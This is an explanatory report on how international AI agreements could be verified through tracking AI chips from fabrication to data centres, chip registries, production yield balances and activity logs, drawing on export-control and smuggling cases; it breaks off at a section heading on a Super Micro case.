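# Tracking AI chips and keeping AI activity logs to verify international agreements

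## Why chip records and activity logs matter to an AI agreement

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks that the others are keeping the rules. An agreement on artificial intelligence might cap the computation used to train a model, or require safety tests before a company releases one widely. No AI agreement with verification appears to be in force, but researchers have proposed ways to verify one. Their designs repeatedly use two kinds of record: an account of the specialised chips that run large AI models (how many exist, who holds them, and where they are), and logs of what those chips and the AI systems on them did.

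An AI chip is a processor for training and running large models, such as Nvidia's H100. A gaming graphics card does similar arithmetic but exchanges data with other cards more slowly, and most proposals don't cover it. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing data through the model and gradually correcting the weights. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both take compute, the amount of calculation done, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 1.5 × 2.25. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so ten of them running at full speed would take about a year to train GPT-3.

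Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the FLOP used in a training run and check the limits by tracking AI chips.

Chip records matter to an AI agreement, even though the worry is about models, partly because nobody can yet look inside a model and prove to a rival what it is like. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, calls present methods for doing so inadequate and focuses instead on compute, which is physical, measurable and hard to copy. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Other inputs to AI are harder to track because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

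### What a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest breakdown of the task. The process starts with a declaration, in which the operator confidentially states which large groups of chips it has and what work they did. ("Operator" means the party under inspection, which many papers call the "prover".) The verifier then has to confirm that the declared work obeys the rules and that the declaration leaves nothing out. Each of these checks has two parts, because an operator can violate each requirement in two ways.

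| What the verifier must establish | How an operator could cheat | Record that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work took place as declared | Pass off one training run as another | Activity logs |
| The declared work obeys the rules | Declare forbidden training data openly and hope that nobody notices | Activity logs, with tests of the models and data |
| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Run a secret training job on declared chips | Activity logs and chip account together |
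| There are no hidden data centres | Buy chips through intermediaries and house them elsewhere | Chip account |

If all four claims hold, every large-scale use of AI chips must have complied with the agreement. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and their framework gives no general assurance about smaller uses.

The breakdown also makes it possible to judge a proposed scheme. An operator who means to cheat will choose the claim where detection is least likely, so the scheme is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier would catch a forged training log 99 times in 100 but a hidden data centre only one time in five. The operator will build the data centre, and the log checks will contribute almost nothing. The framework's designers acknowledge that this reasoning is a simplification, because an operator could also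 split a forbidden project evenly between declared and hidden chips and stay below the threshold for each claim. To prevent this, they would set the threshold for each claim lower than the one in the rule itself, perhaps at half.

### What each record leaves open

Even with a perfect record of every chip, its owner and its address, a verifier would not know whether a given building is training a medical model or a cyberweapon. As Shavit points out, the two jobs need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The verifier may not even know who is using the chips, because a developer can rent capacity in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names this workaround among the weaknesses of any scheme that relies on tracing shipments. The record does let the verifier work out the maximum amount of computation anyone could have done.

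Even perfect logs cover only the chips that produce them, so they leave out any chips the verifier doesn't know about. There may be many of these. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. This is a single estimate of a hidden activity, and it concerns export law, under which the chips' holders never promised to declare them. But even a tenth of that figure would leave tens of thousands of chips outside any log, well above the "thousands" at which undeclared chips become a concern under the framework.

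Checking the third claim, that known data centres did nothing undeclared, requires both chip records and activity logs. The chip records show how much computing an operator could have done, and the logs show how much is accounted for. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips of the H100 class. In 30 days they could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the logs account for 1.6 × 10²⁵, the chips could have done another 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work, about thirty times what was used to train GPT-3. This gap doesn't prove a violation, since much of it may come from chips waiting for data, breaking down or sitting idle. Baker and colleagues list estimating how hard a group of chips should have been working among the open research questions.

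Shavit, then at Harvard, combined chip records and activity logs in a single design in 2023, and later proposals build on it. His scheme has three parts. Software built into each chip occasionally logs a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory; the operator keeps a record of each training run, detailed enough to show where any snapshot came from; and the countries that produce chips monitor the supply chain so that nobody can gather a large stock in secret. The first two parts depend on the third, because an operator with untracked chips could train on them without declaring them, and no inspector would ask for their logs. Shavit presents the scheme as a set of open problems, not a design ready to build. He also concedes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security hardware, which limits how small a training run the scheme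 could reliably detect.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and attestations

A verifier needs evidence for an operator's claims, but the operator will not give its model weights to a rival. Most of the designs address this problem with four cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any file, from a one-line note to a terabyte of weights, into 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash, or to find a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, binding its owner to data that the owner can reveal later. For example, an operator might hand over the hash of its January log on 1 February. If the verifier asks for the log in June, she hashes what she receives and compares the two hashes,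 which will not match if the log was edited in March. Shavit's scheme uses the hash of a weight snapshot in the same way, since only the original weights will reproduce it. If the data are easy to guess, the operator must add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only "4,000 chips", a verifier could discover the number by hashing every plausible one until the hashes matched.

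A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a factory signs a shipping record for 800 chips and a middleman changes the figure to 700, the check fails. An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity or software, such as its serial number or which version of the agreed logging software it runs, that the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Its reliability depends on how hard it is to extract the key or tamper with the chip.

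Cryptographic commitments and signatures can show that nobody changed a record after it was made, but not that the record is true or complete. An operator can commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one, and the signature on a list of 4,000 chips is valid even if the operator owns 6,000. Verifiers need other evidence that nothing is missing, and getting it is a large part of what makes verification difficult.

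### How many records the verifier needs to check

A verifier cannot examine every chip and every log entry. She does not need to, if she picks at random. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the records is false. One random check misses the falsehood with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent checks all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

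If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance that she misses every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she finds at least one about 95% of the time. For the same 95% chance, she needs only 29 checks if 10% of records are false, but nearly 3,000 if 0.1% are. As a rule of thumb, she needs $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the fraction of records that are false.

The formula holds only if a check always recognises a false record. If a check does so only half the time, $p$ halves, and 300 checks have about a 78% chance of catching a false record when 1% of records are false. The operator must also be unable to predict which records will be chosen. It therefore has to commit to its records before the sample is drawn, or it could fix only the ones the verifier is about to request.

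The total number of records does not appear in the formula, but a larger stock of chips still makes the verifier's task harder. An agreement is usually meant to detect a training run of a certain size, and the larger the stock, the smaller the fraction of it that such a run occupies. One per cent of 10,000 chips is 100 chips, while one per cent of 10 million is 100,000, enough for a very large training run.

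Shavit calculates this effect by multiplying the fraction of an operator's chips that a forbidden run would occupy by the chance that a chip in the run logged a snapshot during the inspection period, and using the product in place of $p$. For a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's within 30 days, inspectors would have to examine 243 chips a year at an operator with 1,000 chips, but about 24,300 at an operator with 100,000. A run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times larger, occupies far more chips, so inspectors would have to examine only 771 a year at the larger operator. For the whole world, he assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 a year to catch runs of about that larger size. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy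 Agency had in 2021. So the labour looks manageable for the largest runs, if the hardware works as he hopes.

These percentages apply only to the chips on the list. However many chips the verifier draws, it will never draw an undeclared one, so the supply-chain account has to come first.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have begun to talk about AI risk but, as far as press reports show, not about verification. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts new US-China talks on AI safety among the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19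 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Checking compliance was not among these aims. After the meeting Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this pledge will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Meanwhile, information about chips remains a weapon in the US-China rivalry. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes a US rule of 16 November that requires overseas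 data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion".

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but does not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories disagree about what they want. One OpenAI researcher did not know what form the tools should take, and a Google employee thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification technology, interprets the letter as a call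 for such technology in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, but it has an obvious interest in that reading. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) comes closest to an agenda. It examines how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each can check, and describes mechanisms of varying maturity. It leaves the search for arrangements acceptable to both sides to further research, testing and engagement with the authorities.

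## Counting AI chips as they are manufactured

The factory is the easiest place to start counting AI chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and a missing chip is hard to find because it looks much like any other computer equipment. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from manufacture onwards over searching for secret data centres. The verifier then needs to know how many working chips each factory produced, which is difficult because a large share of the chips a factory makes don't work.

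### From design to server

Every chip starts as a design, a set of files describing its transistors and wiring. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), though Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design some. There are no chips to count at this stage, but an inspector can learn from the design how many copies fit on a silicon wafer and how much memory each chip needs, and she will use both numbers later. She also has to know which model she is counting, because models differ in computing power. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI chips*, a running set of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. That was about 65% more than in the second quarter, but the combined computing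 power of the chips shipped doubled because the newer ones are faster.

Lithography machines print the design onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use it. ASML sells few of these machines and has a record of every buyer. An inspector could visit every machine, but the number of machines sets only a loose upper limit on the number of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects about 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough in theory for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips. (Analysts often measure AI capacity by the electricity it draws.) But the forecast predicts a world supply of only about 370 gigawatts, because other manufacturing steps limit production.

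The printing takes place at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. One wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across, carries dozens of copies of a large AI processor, each of them a logic die. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies, and the five-nanometre process behind most AI chips probably runs at only two or three plants. Foundries already track each wafer by an identification mark. Before cutting a wafer up, they test its dies electrically and map which ones work. An inspector could count the wafers entering and leaving the plant, read the maps and repeat some of the tests.

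The memory comes from other factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They sell the stacks as separate products, so their sales records already show how many they sold, and an inspector could compare that number with the buyers' records.

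A packaging plant then mounts the logic die and several HBM stacks on a common base. TSMC leads in packaging too, and no rival to its CoWoS process has similar scale or yield. The plant has to record how many dies and stacks it receives and how many chips it produces, if only to bill its customers. After packaging, an inspector can recognise and count AI chips by eye.

Specialist companies, many of them in Taiwan, test the packaged chips and reject any that fail. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the rest into servers, often with eight chips to a server or 72 to a rack. By this stage the chips have serial numbers, and an inspector can open a server and check its contents against a list.

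### The production balance

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it. A chip inspector can do the same with wafers and dies:

$$\text{good dies} = \text{wafers} \times \text{dies per wafer} \times \text{yield}.$$

Yield is the fraction of dies that work. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and the inspector expects a yield of 70%. The foundry should then have 420,000 good dies. If it reports a yield of 67%, it is reporting only 402,000, which is 18,000 fewer than expected. The inspector can't tell from the total whether those 18,000 dies were defective because yield fell that month, or whether they worked and the foundry secretly sold them.

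To see whether 18,000 dies matter, suppose each becomes a chip as fast as an H100, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, say 40%. In 100 days the chips would perform

$$18{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is about sixty times the size at which the draft agreement would ban a training run. It is also six times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than the 10²⁶ FLOP in US Executive Order 14110 (both figures from Longterm Wiki), which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The table shows how many dies a run of each size would need, and how large an error in the yield would hide them.

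| Training run | FLOP | Dies needed for 100 days | Yield error that would hide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement's ban | 10²⁴ | about 290 | 0.05 percentage points |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | about 2,900 | 0.5 points |
| Revoked US order's threshold | 10²⁶ | about 29,000 | 5 points |
| Size of Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 145,000 | 24 points |

The last row uses an estimate by Epoch AI for xAI's 2025 model. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a yield figure accurate to within three points would be enough. Under the draft agreement, it would have to be accurate to within 0.05 points, which is hardly realistic because yields vary from wafer to wafer and rise as engineers improve the process. Even that margin is somewhat optimistic, because a run using 8-bit numbers would need only half as many dies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations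 a second in that format, about twice the speed in the example.

The inspector can also count memory, because a logic die is of little use for large-scale training without it. Suppose each chip takes six HBM stacks and the packaging plant declares 402,000 finished chips, which account for 2,412,000 stacks. According to their records, the memory makers delivered 2,460,000. Of the 48,000 left over, inspectors find 36,000 in the storeroom and the scrap bins. The missing 12,000 would be enough for 2,000 chips, so at most 2,000 of the 18,000 unexplained dies could have become complete AI chips of this design. In 100 days those chips could do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is now below the EU threshold but still seven times the draft agreement's limit.

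The comparison is useful because the figures come from companies in South Korea, the United States and Taiwan, so a cheater would have to falsify several companies' records consistently. It fails if the inspector doesn't know about a source of HBM. A cheater could also defeat it by fitting fewer HBM stacks to each chip and accepting slower chips.

The inspector can also examine the rejects. At a yield of 67%, the foundry should have 198,000 of them. If 18,000 of these are actually good dies waiting to be collected, or one in eleven, testing about 33 at random gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the good dies have already left the building, the reject bins will contain 18,000 fewer dies than expected. Both checks require the foundry to keep its rejects until an inspector has seen them. Article V of the draft agreement has a similar rule for finished chips, which counts a broken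 chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

Whether a die counts as "faulty" is partly a commercial judgement. Chip companies often sell dies with the defective parts switched off, and a die that falls short of Nvidia's standard may be good enough for a buyer who can't get anything better.

### Inspectors in the factories

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three would send inspectors into the factories. One of the three, by Scher and Thiergart, would require important production sites to register with a central verifier and firms to document the components they store and pass on. Inspectors would check that each plant's capacity matches its declaration and that nobody is making or shipping chips without permission. They would use cameras, interviews with employees and inventory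 audits, which compare the stock with the company's records.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such inspections as high and think they could be ready in under a year. They rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and components as medium, because many materials may not be specific to AI, and estimate that it would take one to three years to prepare. Their estimates assume that governments have a strong will to cooperate.

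Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of plants that make, or might be making, AI chips. It would follow production from the logic and HBM wafers through packaging, testing and assembly until the chips are in a declared data centre. A plant whose output can't be tracked would have to stop making AI chips. If a plant closed or switched to other products, the body would oversee the change before monitoring ended. The article leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to future annexes, so it sets no accuracy requirement for the count.

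Member countries could trade AI chips with a presumption of approval, but they could sell the machines that make chips only with consensus on the agreement's executive council. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory keeps producing more. A country could join, build up a chip industry with other members' equipment and then leave. To limit this risk, the council could also cap annual production at roughly what is needed to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth.

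As precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former production sites. Inspectors at the gates could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to hold a relevant missile. Inspecting vehicles at the gate would not be enough for chips, because thousands fit in a van and, as they concede, a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. Inspectors inside the factory could identify AI chips partly by their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since current AI chips have far more of it than the phone chips made in some of the same factories.

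Foundries guard their yields closely, and their customers compete with one another, so admitting foreign inspectors would be a large concession. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would also need access to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, but they consider control of production technically sufficient today. Because so few plants make the chips, the parties could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

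They also argue that tracking would still work if the agreement's compute limit fell, since each chip is monitored from fabrication onwards. This seems right for chips that already have a serial number, but it is less convincing for dies, because a limit ten times lower leaves a tenth of the room for error, as the table above shows. Their argument about secret factories is stronger. A plant able to make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build covertly. If less advanced chips were enough for a violation, secret plants would become feasible, but they would still be easier to find than the small data centres that a verifier would have to look for by then.

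### Chips made before the count begins

A production balance covers only chips made after the inspectors arrive. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all AI chips sold so far had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of individual chips, which is 20.2 million. This number is higher because many of the chips are slower than an H100.

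These totals are estimates, not counts of actual chips. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue from AI processors, divides it among chip models using remarks in earnings reports, and then uses estimated prices to calculate how many chips Nvidia shipped. Any error in the estimated price therefore causes an error in the number of chips. For example, sales of $30 billion would mean 1 million chips at $30,000 each, but 1.2 million at $25,000.

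Two estimates of the world's stock of AI chips around the start of 2025 differ by a factor of two. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed 10 million H100-equivalents about three years before the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and its figure of 15 million therefore implies about 5 million at the start of that year. A verifier would need a far more accurate count, because even a 1% error in a count of 20.2 million is 202,000 chips, eleven times the number of unexplained dies in the worked example.

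Much of the stock of AI chips should be easy to account for. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so audits at five companies would cover most of it. The rest is harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are Chinese-owned, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

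Article V of the draft agreement gives governments 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They admit that enforcing their limit of 16 would therefore be challenging.

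If production is under control, this search only has to be done once, because no new chips can join the hidden ones. It also gets easier as the hidden chips age, since Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. Delaying an agreement makes the search harder. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and inspectors would have to find every chip sold before the agreement starts. After that, they could follow random samples of new chips from factory to destruction, as Baker and colleagues propose.

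### China's own supply chain

Most of the checks so far depend on TSMC, ASML and three memory makers, but China is building a supply chain that needs none of them. Huawei designs the chips and SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a target of roughly 750,000 Ascend 950PR processors in 2026, which would still fall short of demand. SMIC makes this chip on a seven-nanometre-class process without EUV machines, so counting those machines would miss it.

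The yield problem is also worse here. SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC on equivalent processes, and a foundry still improving its process can plausibly blame a large gap on a bad month. SMIC plans to raise its seven- and five-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. If all those wafers carried AI chips, at 60 dies each, an error of three percentage points in the yield would be enough to hide 180,000 dies a month. Huawei is also adding two factories whose ownership is unclear, so an inspector may not know whose declaration to check.

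The memory is the least transparent part. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in November that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping chips with what it calls its own HBM, whose maker it has not named. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), a Russian report based on Reuters, cites a source who says that Chinese companies have obtained HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron through grey-market channels since Washington tightened its controls in December 2024. If so, some of the memory in Chinese chips was made in factories whose output an agreement could count, and carefully accounting for the HBM made there should reveal the diversion. That would no longer work once Chinese companies could make enough HBM themselves. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has tested HBM3, an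 older generation, and planned to start production in 2026.

A verifier could not ignore China, even though its share of the world's AI computing power is modest for now, because the draft agreement bans runs that need only a few hundred chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power that companies have sold since 2022 went to China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% went to the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Under Article VI, SMIC would have to accept the same monitoring as TSMC or stop making AI chips.

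### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

Huawei has used processor dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, even though US export rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The order appears to have come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. Officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies.

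That is over a hundred times the gap in the worked example, but a production balance would not have caught it. TSMC made the dies openly for a paying customer, and its count of wafers and good dies could have been accurate. The false information was about who would receive the dies. An inspector might have noticed that the design closely resembled a Huawei processor, or asked where Sophgo would use so many large dies.

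The US Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a rule that made foundries do much of this investigation. They had to presume that any chip made on a 16-nanometre or finer process was a restricted data-centre chip. They could drop this presumption if the department had approved the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Foundries also had to report to the department their sales to designers who were authorised to order such chips but not yet fully approved, and to pass on what they had learned about those customers.

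## Following chips from the factory to the data centre

A correct count of the dies TSMC sold to Sophgo would not have shown that Huawei would get them. A verifier therefore also has to know who owns each chip and where it is. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), neither exporters nor US officials can reliably tell who holds an AI chip after it leaves the United States. Most of the evidence on tracing chips comes from US export controls, which ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China.

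### How chips reach their users

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips are sold. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy finished servers from a builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors are wholesalers, and only a few are large, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to the final user and instead supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

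Records of where chips go tend to stop at the reseller. US law holds Nvidia or a server builder responsible for a later resale only if it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. An exporter must ask questions when an order looks suspicious, and it is not allowed to protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. US law also applies to foreign resellers, but investigators would need their records, and prosecutors would need another country to extradite the suspects.

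Inventing a buyer is also easy. Anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while CNAS notes that investigators can take years to expose one and put it on the US blacklist. Inspecting the buyer's data centre may not catch this, because a single visit shows only where the chips are that day. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China.

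### What a chip registry would record

A chip registry would work like a country's register of vehicles, with one entry for each chip. To be useful to a verifier, an entry would need at least:

- the chip's serial number and model, and the public key that matches the secret key inside it;
- the serial number of the server that contains it;
- the owner, and whoever ultimately controls the owner;
- the address, down to the building;
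- the chip's status (in transit, in storage, in use, broken or destroyed);
- the customer, if a cloud company rents the chip out.

The entry would have to change whenever something happens to the chip.

| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Packaging plant or chip designer | A new entry opens |
| Assembly | Server builder | The server's number joins the chip's |
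| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | Owner, once the two reports agree |
| Move | Sender and receiving site | Address |
| Rental | Cloud company | Customer |
| Failure | Owner, and the maker if it takes the chip back | Status; the replacement has its own entry |
| Destruction | Owner, and an inspector who watches | The entry closes |

Suppose a server builder sells 100 servers, containing 800 chips, to a reseller. The builder reports the 800 serial numbers and the buyer's name, and the registry marks the chips as in transit. The buyer then has, say, seven days to scan the delivery and confirm what arrived. If it confirms only 792, the other eight stay under the builder's name, and the builder has to explain where they are. Without the buyer's confirmation, a company could keep chips for a secret project and record them as sold to a customer that never received them.

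Trade statistics allow a crude version of this matching. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Serial numbers would make it possible to identify the servers missing from the Malaysian records.

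Customs forms have other weaknesses as a substitute for a registry. The American non-profit C4ADS followed $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some forms gave no weight or freight cost, and some listed suspiciously round values. Vietnam has plants that test chips, so a shipment there from Taiwan looks normal even if the chips then go on to Hong Kong. A registry would have to record each trip for testing as a move, with a deadline for the chip's return.

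Reported failures need similar care, since an owner could declare a working chip broken and sell it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so a report of 3,000 would need an explanation. But the normal rate is still uncertain, because the centre replaced only about five chips a year.

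Comparing the two companies' reports does not work if the same person controls both, because a shell company will confirm any delivery its owner wants it to. The registry therefore has to record who ultimately controls each company that owns chips, and someone has to inspect the chips in person.

### Who would keep the registry

The published proposals mostly give the job of tracking chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The least demanding proposal, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), is for BIS to use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central list of serial numbers and owners, from which it could pick chips to check. They would like the list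 to include re-exports from third countries but doubt that every government would cooperate.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied the idea before the 2024 US election, would have makers register high-end chips when they produce them and owners report every transfer. The United States already makes its companies report transfers of military technology, but the group found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The US government could threaten to cut foreign companies off from American suppliers, though the group expects allies to object. The group also thought the government could deal with just two or three chip companies, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market and most other designers rented out their chips rather than selling them. That is reasonable for an export rule, but an AI agreement would also have to cover the chips that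 Google keeps for itself.

China is unlikely to accept a registry run by the US Commerce Department. An agreement could follow nuclear practice, in which each country keeps its own accounts and an international agency audits them.

Owners also need a reason to keep their entries up to date, and a deposit could provide one. The maker of a $30,000 chip might pay $1,500 into a fund, which would return $300 a year for five years to the registered owner. An unclaimed payment would suggest that the chip's entry is out of date. This might work on careless owners, but hardly on smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the original price, which is a profit of at least $15,000 on a $30,000 chip.

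### Checking the records against the chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods that BIS, or auditors working with it, could introduce within about a year. These are the ratings for the ones that rely on documents, visits, video or the chips themselves. (They also rate a method that estimates a chip's location from signal delays.)

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
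| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random request to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

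An auditor can trace documents by picking chips at random and following each one's paperwork from the factory to its final building. The auditor compares the export licence, purchase order and invoice with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. This is cheap, and software could do much of the reading. But documents are easy to forge, and Avellar and Grunewald think the method works only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

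Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, of which 74 reached China. The group allegedly used forged papers and shell companies, and declared Japan as the destination. An auditor who read only the Taiwanese export file would have found nothing wrong. She would have had to ask for proof of delivery from Japan and check whether the buyer was a real business.

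Before an on-site inspection, the data centre sends in its licence, its list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list and take photographs that record the time and place. To do this well, they need a list that the owner didn't write. BIS has records of what exporters shipped to each buyer, but those records don't show which chips the buyer has since moved or sold. Even without a good list, an inspector can notice that a building is too small for the chips it supposedly contains.

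### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

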